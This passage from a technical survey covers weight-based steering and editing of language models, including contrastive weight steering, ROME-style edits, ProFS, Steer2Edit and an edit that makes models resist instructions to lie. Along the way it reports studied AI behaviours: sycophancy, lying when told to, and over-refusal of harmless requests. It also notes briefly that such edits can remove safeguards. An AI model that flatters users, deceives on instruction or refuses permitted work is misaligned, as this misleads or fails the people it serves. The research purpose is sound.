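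Subtracting the same vector should therefore have raised the score. Sun and colleagues write that it did, but their table gives 3.44, below the model's starting score. The other four traits show the same pattern. The altered models also began to answer questions about themselves with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. Sun and colleagues found that all ten vectors overlapped and suggest that each also encodes general conversational habits, which subtraction removes along with the trait.

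A toy case shows how a second fine-tuning run can help. Suppose a model has two weights. The first affects how conversational its answers are, and the second affects the trait. Training on high-trait dialogues changes the weights by $(3,1)$, and training on low-trait dialogues changes them by $(3,-1)$. Subtracting the low-trait update moves the model by $(-3,1)$, which raises the trait a little and damages conversation a lot. The difference between the two updates is

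$$(3,1) - (3,-1) = (0,2),$$

so the shared part disappears and only the trait remains. Adding half of this difference changes the trait as much as the first training run did, and leaves conversation alone.

The contrast removes only what the two runs share. Suppose the high-trait answers also happen to be longer, and a third weight controls length. The updates might then be $(3,1,1)$ and $(3,-1,0)$, with a difference of $(0,2,1)$, so adding this vector also makes the answers longer. In real updates, even the shared unwanted parts match only approximately, because each training run takes a different path.

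### How contrastive weight steering works

Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), turned this idea into a method called contrastive weight steering. They wanted to make better use of narrow training data. Developers may be able to judge a model's behaviour confidently only in situations much simpler than those in which it will be used, and ordinary training on such narrow data can generalise in unintended ways.

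The method starts with two system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one for a trait, such as flattering the user, and one for its opposite. The model answers a set of simple questions under each prompt. Fierro and Roger then delete the prompts and fine-tune one copy of the original model on each set of answers. Deleting the prompts is essential because the model could otherwise predict the flattering answers from the instruction to flatter, and training would do little to put the trait into the weights.

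This gives two sets of weights, $\theta_+$ for the trait and $\theta_-$ for its opposite, and their difference is the steering vector:

$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_- = \tau_+ - \tau_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + k\,w.$$

The original weights cancel, so $w$ is also the difference between two task vectors. A positive $k$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The starting point $\theta$ can be the original model or a model later fine-tuned from it. Fierro and Roger used LoRA for both runs and stopped training when the error on held-out examples was lowest. They preferred LoRA to full fine-tuning because it worked better for monitoring, which uses the same vectors.

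Other work supports the idea that such vectors carry over to later versions of a model. Sun and colleagues added their English-trained personality vectors to a Korean model built on the same Llama model, and the high-extraversion vector raised its extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44. They also raised the score of a model that role-plays Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9. They used single task vectors, without subtracting a contrasting one.

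### The behavioural experiments

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with fine-tuning on the narrow data and with activation steering. Their activation vectors, known as persona vectors, came from the same kind of contrasting answers. They first tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on questions that differed more from the training data than those in earlier studies of activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what the answers claimed and not just their tone.

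Another experiment produced sycophancy as a by-product of ordinary training. The model was trained to find greatest common divisors on questions in which the user suggested an answer, such as 6 for 12 and 18, and the suggestion was always correct. The model could therefore succeed either by doing the calculation or by agreeing with the user. In the test the user was always wrong, so agreement led to mistakes. Steering the weights against sycophancy again worked better than steering the activations. Fierro and Roger describe weight steering as a partial remedy across such cases, though it preserved the model's gains on the task.

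They also steered towards "evil" and gave the model multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. When the model had to answer directly, weight steering carried over to these questions better than activation steering did. When it could reason first, the results depended surprisingly strongly on the exact prompt format. Activation steering also more often produced final answers that did not match the reasoning before them.

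In the last experiment, Fierro and Roger tried to restore refusals in a model they had fine-tuned to solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, without ever refusing. They used only a narrow set of extremely harmful questions to restore refusals, then tested the model on harmful requests worded like mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals on these requests, but activation steering with the same refusal data did not.

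The simplest baseline, mixing the refusal examples into the mathematics training, also generalised surprisingly well, so this experiment does not show that weight steering is better than ordinary training on the same data. One practical advantage of weight steering is that users can apply it to a finished model and adjust its strength without retraining.

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering using only one way of finding activation vectors. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, trained vectors did far better than averaged ones. Some of weight steering's advantage may therefore come from training the vector rather than from applying it to the weights.

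Fierro and Roger list several other limitations. Their tasks were simple and controlled, they tried only one form of weight addition, and they looked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. They did little to optimise the method, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what it can do. The most important limitation for safety is that people have to recognise misbehaviour before they can write a prompt for it, and a vector built from obvious cases may leave subtler misbehaviour unchanged.

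They also did not steer during fine-tuning, which earlier work on activations had sometimes found more effective than steering afterwards. Nadaf's results suggest that this could be hard to do in the weights. Blocking misalignment-related directions in the weight gradient had almost no effect. When Nadaf instead allowed the relevant matrices to change only along those directions, the rate of misaligned answers reached 11.5%, less than half the rate in ordinary training. Updates along these directions can therefore teach some misalignment, but training can also produce it without them. This does not contradict the steering results, because blocking a direction during training is a different operation from adding a vector afterwards, but it does suggest that different changes to the weights may produce the same behaviour.

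### A comparison by another group

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, used a version of contrastive weight steering as a baseline for their own method. They wanted six models of 1 to 12 billion parameters to refuse one category of harmful request, such as requests about crime, without refusing harmless requests on similar topics. They trained one copy of each model to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal and another to begin with agreement, then took the difference between the two copies' weights. The baseline changes only the MLPs' output matrices, and their own method restricts the change further, to the neurons that seem to contribute most to refusal.

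The weight steering baseline compares well with activation steering. For crime on Gemma-3-4B, activation steering made the model refuse 90.2% of harmful requests but also 68.0% of harmless ones, while weight steering made it refuse 83.0% of harmful requests and only 3.0% of harmless ones. This supports Fierro and Roger's conclusion with different models, though the activation steering method was again basic.

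Plain weight steering could also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised refusals of harmful crime requests from 42.2% to 86.0%, and refusals of harmless ones from 1.2% to 15.4%. With the restricted edit, the model refused 83.6% of harmful requests and 2.6% of harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of neurons. However, when they chose the strength of their own edit, they capped refusals of harmless requests at 10% in this category, a limit that plain weight steering exceeded. They describe tuning the baselines only on refusals of harmful requests, so a weaker plain edit might have closed some of the gap.

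A further control gives mixed support for choosing neurons carefully. Kasliwal and colleagues repeated their edit with the neurons that seemed least important for refusal. Average refusal of harmful requests was about 20 points lower than with the chosen neurons on Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 4 points lower on Gemma-3-4B, so nearly the same behaviour could come from quite different weights. All of these results come from a single random seed, and the researchers who made the comparison have a rival method.

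### Why addition works at all

A neural network is highly nonlinear, so it is not obvious that adding weight differences should do anything sensible. Fierro and Roger's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds almost linearly. Let $f$ be some output of the model, such as the score it gives to a sycophantic answer, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be two weight-space vectors. For small changes,

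$$f(\theta + k_1w_1 + k_2w_2) \approx f(\theta) + k_1\,g^{\top}w_1 + k_2\,g^{\top}w_2 + \tfrac12 k_1^2\,w_1^{\top}Mw_1 + \tfrac12 k_2^2\,w_2^{\top}Mw_2 + k_1k_2\,w_1^{\top}Mw_2.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $f$ and $M$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The terms with $g$ are linear, so doubling the strength doubles their effect, and the effects of two vectors add up. The terms with $M$ are quadratic and make the total effect deviate from this pattern. Halving both strengths halves the linear terms but divides the quadratic terms by four, so the linear terms dominate when the changes are small enough.

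The terms with $k_1^2$ and $k_2^2$ bend the response along a single vector, while the term with $k_1k_2$ makes the two vectors interfere with each other. One can occur without the other. Take a model with two weights and the output $f(a,b) = 2a + b - 2ab$. Starting from $(0,0)$, the response is straight along both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and one step raises the output by 2 or by 1, respectively. Taking both steps raises it by only 1, although the separate effects add up to 3.

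*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect near-linearity. Early in fine-tuning the weights are still close to $\theta_0$, so every step follows roughly the gradient of the loss at that point, and the task vector satisfies

$$\tau \propto -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0)\big],$$

where the average runs over the training examples. The task vector is then like one long gradient step from the original model. The argument applies to the initial phase of training, and it becomes weaker as training continues and the gradient changes.

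*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) provides more direct evidence by comparing the activations of a model that has received two task vectors with those of two models that have received one each. In the last five blocks of layers, the first model's activations were approximately the sum of the other two models' activations. The test used a strength of 0.4, where a linear approximation should work better than at full strength. The paper does not explain why adding activations should give a model that can do both tasks.

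In language models, Sun and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the strength of a personality vector and the score for its trait, at strengths up to twice that of the original fine-tuning. Agreeableness scores, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, and the models' ability to follow instructions stayed stable. This shows that scaling one vector can adjust a trait by degrees, but the relationship may not be linear. Even $y = k^2$ has a correlation of 0.97 with $k$ between 0 and 2.

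Some of Sun and colleagues' other results are incompatible with a linear response. Openness fell both when they added the low-openness vector and when they subtracted it, whereas a linear effect would have changed sign. Xu and colleagues also observed saturation at high strengths, which is another departure from linearity. Near-linearity is therefore a reasonable explanation for moderate changes, but anyone who uses a vector has to test how far it holds.

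### Adding several vectors at once

Developers will often want to change several behaviours in the same model, which makes interference a practical problem. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured it separately from the bending along each vector. They fine-tuned models on mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses, and then added pairs of the resulting vectors at 36 combinations of strengths. For each combination they predicted the model's scores for the next token from the two vectors' separate effects,

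$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_a + \ell_b - \ell_0,$$

where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the scores with one vector added and $\ell_0$ are the original ones. They turned these scores into probabilities $p_{\text{add}}$ and compared them with the probabilities $p_{ab}$ of the model that had received both vectors:

$$R = \frac{\text{average } \mathrm{JSD}(p_{ab},\,p_{\text{add}})}{\text{average } \mathrm{JSD}(p_{ab},\,p_0)}.$$

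JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, and $p_0$ are the original model's probabilities. $R$ is zero if the effects add up exactly. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so if $R$ is 9%, the prediction is off by roughly 30% of the distance the model has moved.

On code prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a code vector and a random vector of the same length gave an $R$ of about 0.4%. Adding the code vector to a mathematics vector gave 2.5%, and adding it to a safety vector gave 8.5%. Two vectors from separate training runs on the same task gave 9.3%, although Zhu and colleagues had expected almost no interference between them. Related vectors seem to interfere more than unrelated ones. The same-task result is harder to interpret, because adding two similar vectors also moves the weights about twice as far in one direction,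 where the model's response may no longer be linear.

The amount of interference depended on the prompt. The code and safety pair had an $R$ about 6 points higher than the code and mathematics pair on code prompts and 7.6 points higher on general instructions, but only 0.1 points higher on mathematics prompts. The differences on code and instruction prompts also appeared in models of 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and after full fine-tuning of the smallest. Simple comparisons of the vectors, such as the angle between them, did not predict which new pairs would interfere. Zhu and colleagues did better with a rough forecast based on the kinds of task. They made it before training vectors for summarisation and translation, and it ranked all eight of the main comparisons correctly. However, those comparisons share many trained models, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent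 tests would.

The wording around a prompt also changed the result. With public code problems in their raw form, the gap between the two pairs was 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same problems into the template from the fine-tuning data, the gap shrank to 0.3. They expected it to shrink with a second template that the fine-tuning had not used, but it grew to 12.5. They conclude that tests in the training format can hide interference. According to a companion study, the gap shrank in the training template because each vector has a much larger effect by itself there, which increases the denominator of $R$ and makes the interaction look small in comparison. Whether that counts as hidden interference or as a vector that works well in its intended format depends on how people will use the model. Zhu and colleagues' main measure also covers only the first token of an answer. When they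 tested whether the models' code ran correctly, the results were too uncertain to show interference or rule it out.

Interference between personality vectors may make traits harder to control. When Sun and colleagues added five vectors at once, the average correlation between strength and trait score fell from above 0.9 to about 0.58. Randomly deleting half the entries of each vector and scaling up the rest, a technique called DARE, raised it to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt reached 0.83. Interference may not explain the whole drop, because Sun and colleagues had to keep each strength between 0.1 and 0.4 to preserve the models' ability to follow instructions. They had tested single vectors at strengths up to 2, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the range of strengths is narrow.

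Kasliwal and colleagues merged two of their restricted refusal edits in Gemma-3-4B, one for sexual content and one for health. Compared with using each edit alone, merging them lowered refusals of harmful requests from 88.2% to 82.2% for sexual content and from 53.0% to 39.6% for health. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from about 6% to 1.6%. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as a sign that merging made the edits more selective, but all three rates would also have fallen if merging had weakened both edits.

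## Writing a chosen direction into or out of the weights

Task arithmetic gets its weight changes from fine-tuning runs. Other methods calculate the change with a formula instead, usually from the activations a model produces on a small set of examples. Most of these calculated changes have low rank, so one can state which directions they read and which they write. Researchers first used such edits to change single facts, and later adapted them to toxicity, refusal and lying.

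### Storing a fact in an MLP matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats the output matrix $W$ of an MLP as a store of facts. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", the neurons of the MLP take on some pattern of activity $k_*$ at the last token of the name. The matrix turns this pattern into a vector that carries information about the tower into the residual stream. To make the model place the tower in Rome, ROME needs a different output vector, $v_*$. It finds $v_*$ by gradient descent on that single vector, with all weights frozen, until the model answers "Rome". The change to the weights then follows from a formula:

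$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

ROME's write direction is the difference between the target output $v_*$ and the current output $Wk_*$, and the edited matrix $W'$ maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, and it turns the read direction away from patterns that are common in that text. Suppose $k_* = (1,1)$, and the first neuron is usually three times as active as the second, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The read direction is then $(0.1, 0.9)$, and the edit adds the full change to the output for $k_*$ but only 0.3 of it for the ordinary input $(3,0)$. Without $C$, the read direction would be $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the edit would add 1.5 times the change for that ordinary input.

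MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), stores thousands of facts at once and spreads the work over several layers. If the columns of $K$ are the activity patterns for the new facts and the columns of $R$ are the changes in output they need, each layer receives

$$\Delta W = RK^{\top}(C_0 + KK^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is a weighted version of $C$. This is the least-squares compromise between storing the new facts and leaving other outputs alone, so each fact is only approximately right. The rank of the change is at most the number of facts. A later method, AlphaEdit, first identifies the directions that a set of protected inputs uses, and restricts the edit to the remaining ones.

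### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name until the model lost the answer, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. MLPs in the middle layers had the largest effect, which seemed to explain why editing them worked.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that tracing results gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers far from those tracing identified. This contradicts the explanation above, which implies that edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. When the researchers made the editing task more like tracing, one version did show a relationship, but the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.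 A likely reason is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact in the original model, while an edit only has to add the new information to the residual stream early enough for later layers to use it, which is possible in many layers.

Later work has found the same gap between locating a behaviour and editing it. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, looked for layers where toxic inputs produced much larger gradients than neutral ones. These were early layers in TinyLlama and late layers in Llama-3.2-3B, and in both models the attention parts and the MLPs scored highly at similar depths. Editing the MLPs reduced the share of outputs flagged by PolyGuard, a safety classifier, by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B, but editing the attention parts increased it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Kasliwal and colleagues' control experiment provides similar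 evidence, because on one model the neurons that seemed least important for refusal worked almost as well as those that seemed most important.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, report a more encouraging result. They start from the problem that fact editors need an old answer and a new one, while a toxic sentence has no single correct replacement. FORGE therefore constructs a target. It scans the model's output for the point where toxicity first passes a threshold, finds the nearby token whose removal lowers toxicity most, and tries other likely tokens in its place. This gives a set of tokens to suppress and a set of acceptable ones. An editor can then raise the score of an acceptable token $a$ above that of a toxic token $b$. If it edits only the unembedding matrix, the gap between the scores is

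$$(w_a - w_b)^{\top}h,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are rows of the matrix and $h$ is the final stream at that position. The gap is linear in the weights, so the editor can guarantee a chosen margin there. Hsu and colleagues compared this editor with one that adapts AlphaEdit to MLP layers. Which of the two did better varied across five models, and a causal test of the depth at which toxicity signals concentrate explained the pattern. Locating a behaviour may therefore help in choosing between very different kinds of edit, even if it does not identify the best layer, although five models are few for such a conclusion.

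### ProFS: removing toxic directions

ProFS, a method from 2024, removes toxic directions with the same kind of projection that removes a single direction from a matrix's output. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describe its steps. It starts with pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, computes an average residual-stream vector for each text, and subtracts one from the other within each pair. It also centres the data, so that features common to both kinds of text have less influence. ProFS then takes the singular value decomposition of the differences and puts the strongest few directions into the columns of a matrix $V$. In selected layers, it replaces the output matrix of the MLP:

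$$P = I - VV^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = PW.$$

The decomposition separates what the pairs have in common from what varies between them. If two pairs differ by $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the strongest direction is $(1,0)$, with a singular value of about 4.24, and the second is $(0,1)$, with 1.41. Removing only the first direction takes out the consistent difference and leaves the part that changes sign, which is probably unrelated to toxicity.

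The strength of a projection can be adjusted only by changing the number of directions and layers, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, which limits how much it can change the weights. But it acts on every input, so the model also loses anything else these MLPs wrote along the same directions, possibly including what it needs to recognise or discuss an insult. Attention heads and unedited layers can still write toxic content to the residual stream.

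### Steer2Edit: a separate strength for each component

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, are a different group from the one that made the personality vectors. They convert a steering vector into many small weight edits. For the attention part and the MLP of each layer, the vector $v$ is the usual difference of averages between two groups of responses. They then edit the output matrix of every attention head and the output column of every MLP neuron. If $W$ is one of these components, its edit is

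$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^{\top}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v\rVert}.$$

The write direction $\hat v$ ensures that the edit changes the output only along the steering vector.

The read direction $\hat k$ determines how strongly the edit acts on each input. For an input $h$, the product $\hat k^{\top}h$ is proportional to $v^{\top}Wh$, which measures how much the component already writes along $v$. The edit is therefore large on inputs where the component was already contributing to the behaviour or working against it, and small elsewhere. Sun and colleagues derive $\hat k$ by finding the read direction that makes the edit's contribution correlate most strongly with the component's existing contribution.

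Multiplying out the formula shows that the edit rescales what the component writes along $\hat v$ by the factor $1 + \lambda/\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert$ and leaves the rest of its output alone. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat v = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat k = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the top row grows by 20%, to $(3.6, 4.8)$. With $\lambda = -5$ the row becomes zero, as it would under a ProFS projection along $\hat v$. Steer2Edit can thus strengthen or weaken a direction by a different amount in each component, while ProFS can only remove it.

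The strength $\lambda$ depends on an importance score,

$$g = \cos(v,\,W\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the component's average input. The score is positive if the component typically writes towards the behaviour and negative if it writes against it. Sun and colleagues choose all the strengths together, rewarding agreement with the scores and penalising both the number and the size of the edits. The solution is

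$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\;0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

A larger $\rho$ makes the edits smaller overall, and $\alpha$ sets how many components are left unedited. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, which are within the range they used for attention heads in Llama 2, a component that scores 0.20 gets $\lambda = 1$, one that scores $-0.18$ gets $\lambda = -0.5$, and one that scores 0.10 gets $\lambda = 0$.

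Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit's effect on refusal using harmful requests with jailbreak text, which attackers generate to get past a model's safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 49.9% of these requests before the edit and 88.2% after it, but its average accuracy on mathematics, code and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. An edit for truthfulness raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's preference for true answers over false ones on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 40.3% to 53.1%, and lowered its average accuracy from 65.8% to 62.7%. At the same level of ability, Steer2Edit beat the best activation steering method by 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning of models that think before answering, averaged over two models per task.

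The edited Llama 2 also refused more harmless requests that sound risky, about 66% compared with 60.1% originally. Steering that caused the same amount of over-refusal left the model about 28 points less resistant to jailbreaks than the edit did, so the edit did more than make the model refuse more requests of every kind. The edit may still mix refusal with topic, because its vector came from the difference between refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones, which differ in both.

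Sun and colleagues also replaced parts of the formula to see which mattered. They rated each version by multiplying its score on the target behaviour by its score on ability tests.

| Version | Target behaviour | Ability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer2Edit | 0.786 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| Read direction: average input | 0.761 | 0.406 | 0.309 |
| Read direction: strongest singular vector of $W$ | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.349 |
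| Importance score not normalised | 0.413 | 0.094 | 0.039 |
| Same number of components, chosen by a hard cut-off | 0.606 | 0.447 | 0.271 |
| Every component edited | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.076 |

The two worst versions lost most of their general ability. The design of the comparison may explain part of this loss, since Sun and colleagues kept the other settings constant and an unnormalised score needs a different threshold. Not every model followed the averages. On Gemma-2-2B, editing every component gave a slightly better product than the full method. The reasoning edits also lowered accuracy more than the average suggests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the edited Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 44.4% correctly, while the version that reads along the strongest singular vector reasoned for longer and reached 67.5%.

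The strengths $\lambda$ also show where Steer2Edit acts. For refusal and truthfulness it mostly changed a few attention heads, and for reasoning length it changed many MLP neurons across the network. When Sun and colleagues restricted edits to either attention heads or MLP neurons, the kind of component with the larger edits also produced most of the effect. This is better agreement between location and editing than Hase and colleagues found for facts, but the test is coarse because it compares two types of component and not individual layers.

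### Weakening the response to harmful instructions

In October 2026, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, published a method that selects individual weights instead of directions. They wanted models to give honest answers even when told to lie. They took 25 general-knowledge questions and asked each one with an instruction to answer falsely and with an instruction to answer truthfully. For every input coordinate $j$ of every attention and MLP matrix, they measured its average activity under the two instructions, $n_j^F$ and $n_j^T$. Each weight then gets the score

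$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{r\,n_j^F - n_j^T}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 0.37$, the score is positive only if the coordinate is at least 2.7 times as active under the instruction to lie. Activities of 6 and 2 give a positive score, while 5 and 2 do not. In each matrix, the method multiplies the 4% of weights with the highest scores by a number below one. Multiplying by zero deletes these weights, and multiplying by a negative number reverses their sign.

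Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had a positive contrast score between the two instructions. The rest of the 4% selected for editing were mostly tiny weights included to reach that percentage. Editing the positive-scoring weights alone worked as well as the full edit, and editing only the others did almost nothing.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested the edit mainly on Liars' Bench, where the system prompt tells the model to deceive the user, and AI Liar, a set of questions with instructions to lie. An answer counts as honest if it matches what the unedited model says when asked plainly. They report that the edit raised the average honest rate across five models from 63.0% to 84.9% on Liars' Bench and from 54.5% to 79.4% on AI Liar. The edited models' rates were 6.2 and 4.6 percentage points above the strongest alternative. They describe the gain as significant on three of the five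 models and within noise on the other two.

There are several reasons to treat these gains with caution. The printed averages do not match the five rows of results above them, which average 87.2% and 82.8%, but they do match if the OLMo-2-7B figures are replaced with those the appendices give for the 1-billion-parameter version. The table also puts the edit 3.4 points ahead of an honesty prompt on OLMo-2-7B, while an appendix puts the prompt 9 to 17 points ahead on OLMo-2 models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also had more chances to find a good setting for the edit, because they tried 30 combinations of prompt set and strength for each model, compared with 15 settings for steering and three honesty prompts. When they used the best single prompt set for all models, the edit's lead shrank to 1.8 points on Liars' Bench and disappeared on AI Liar, and neither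 result differed significantly from zero.

The edit did generalise to new ways of giving the instruction. A separate experiment on four models tested whether edits and steering vectors built from one prompt format worked on others, such as multiple-choice questions or an instruction hidden in a retrieved document. Honesty rates averaged 95.8% with the edit and 83.4% with steering at one layer. Multi-turn conversations were harder. When a model had already given a false answer and the user asked again, the edit did 14.3 points worse on average than the alternative chosen for comparison.

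The edit seems to weaken obedience to orders to say something false, rather than dishonesty in general. It had no effect when the prompt gave the model an incentive to lie without ordering it to. Edits built from prompts that asked for a wrong answer as fiction reduced lying by 22.2 points, and those built from prompts that asked for one as an honest mistake reduced it by 18.3, compared with 13.5 for edits built from explicit orders to lie. This helps explain the main side effect. On four of the models, compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as playing a character who holds a false belief, fell by 8 to 29 points because the models corrected the claim. Accuracy on MMLU also fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, and performance on a test of following formatting instructions fell by 6.2 points.

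Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built an edit against instructed sexism from 25 questions about gender, paired with instructions to give sexist or fair answers. On 116 new prompts, the edit reduced sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3% on average. A prompt asking for fairness reduced them to 30.2%, and activation steering reduced them to 50.9%. Combining the edit with the prompt reduced them to 11.9%. The sexism edit for Llama also made the model more honest when told to lie, although the prompts used to build the edit never mentioned lying. The two edits probably share some weights that help the model follow instructions of this kind.

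On three models, applying the falsehood edit to only the first 13 to 16 layers, out of 28 to 32, recovered 95% of the gain. In some models, the positive-scoring weights were mostly in the layers that produced the effect. In others, they were spread throughout the network or mostly in later layers, even though the effect still came from the first half.

### When edits break the model

Strong edits can destroy a model's ability to produce text. Perplexity, a common measure of this damage, is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 30 options. Beniwal and Singh measured it after subtracting a rank-one matrix from the weights of several layers:

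$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,\frac{\delta\,\mu_T^{\top}}{\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2}, \qquad \delta = \mu_T - \mu_N.$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ are the average inputs to the matrix for toxic and neutral text. As printed, the formula fits only matrices with inputs and outputs of equal size, which MLP output matrices do not have, so the implementation must differ in some detail. These are some of the results for edits to MLPs:

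| Model | Layers | Strength $\alpha$ | Flagged by PolyGuard (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 28.2 → 24.8 | 29.9 → 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 37.8 → 32.2 | 22.2 → 24.8 |
| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 44.6 → 29.8 | 17.6 → 19.5 |
| Qwen | 10 | 5 | 44.8 → 38.2 | 18.2 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8 → 0.0 | 22.2 → 9,297.4 |

Editing ten layers at a strength of 20 raised the perplexity of Gemma-2-2B from 29.9 to 1,744.6, and PolyGuard flagged 21 percentage points more of its output. Llama-3.2-3B stopped producing coherent text under the same settings, but PolyGuard flagged none of its output. A toxicity score is therefore meaningless once a model's output is incoherent. Beniwal and Singh recommend editing no more than five layers, at strengths of 1 to 5.

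Beniwal and Singh attribute the collapse to changes that add up across layers. The read direction probably contributes too. They expect neutral inputs to be perpendicular to $\mu_T$ and so pass through unchanged, but average activations for different texts usually share a large component. If $\mu_T = (10,1)$ and $\mu_N = (10,-1)$, a neutral input triggers the edit 98% as strongly as a toxic one. The edit is then almost a constant shift, which at strength 20 moves every input by about 20 times the difference between the toxic and neutral averages. ROME uses its matrix $C$ to prevent this sort of overlap.

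An edit can also do harm without visibly reducing fluency. In the thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Banerjee (2025) measured how often Llama-2-7B gave harmful pseudocode answers after edits to different layers, on subjects from biotechnology to banking. The paper behind that part of the thesis, *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*, reports that editing with ROME made harmful responses more common. Nothing in ROME's formula specifically protects refusals, because $C$ describes activity on ordinary text, where harmful requests are rare. FORGE checks for some failures of this kind by regenerating the sentence after each edit and undoing the edit if the sentence has become more toxic. Because it checks only that sentence, it can't detect damage to refusals elsewhere.

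The same algebra can write a direction into a model's weights or out of them, so anyone with access to the weights can use this algebra to remove safeguards as well as to add them.

### How weight edits compare with other training-free methods

Nearly all of these results come from the methods' own developers, who also chose the rival methods and their settings. Sun and colleagues, for example, found that AlphaEdit raised refusal only from 49.9% to 50.3%, but they applied it to a single MLP layer and to a task it was not designed for.

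Si and colleagues ran the broadest independent comparison of methods that need no training. They tested prompts, activation steering and changes to how a model selects its next token, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Prompts reduced unsafe answers but could make models less truthful, more biased and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Activation steering did more to improve truthfulness and reduce bias, but often reduced general ability. Changing token selection brought modest improvements with little damage.

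These experiments left out weight edits because the only one in the survey, ProFS, mainly targets toxic text, which was outside their focus. The results therefore provide a standard that weight edits should meet but don't show whether they meet it. The survey also shows that such comparisons are usually narrow. Of its 27 papers, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe answers or resist jailbreaks, few examined side effects such as over-refusal, and only about half tested models above 12 billion parameters.

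## Splitting weight matrices into interpretable components

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to write a network as a sum of simple parts, each with its own function, before anyone chooses a behaviour to study. With task arithmetic and closed-form edits, researchers choose the behaviour first and then find weights to change. Decomposition has so far worked only partly, and only in small models, but if it worked fully, a researcher could look up the parts that a model uses to refuse a request and change only those.

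### What a good decomposition requires

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, stated the goals of the approach. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space, with zeros for all the weights that aren't involved. Removing this vector should change the model's output on text that uses the fact and leave all other output alone. The researchers call such vectors parameter components, and they want a set of them with these properties:

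- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

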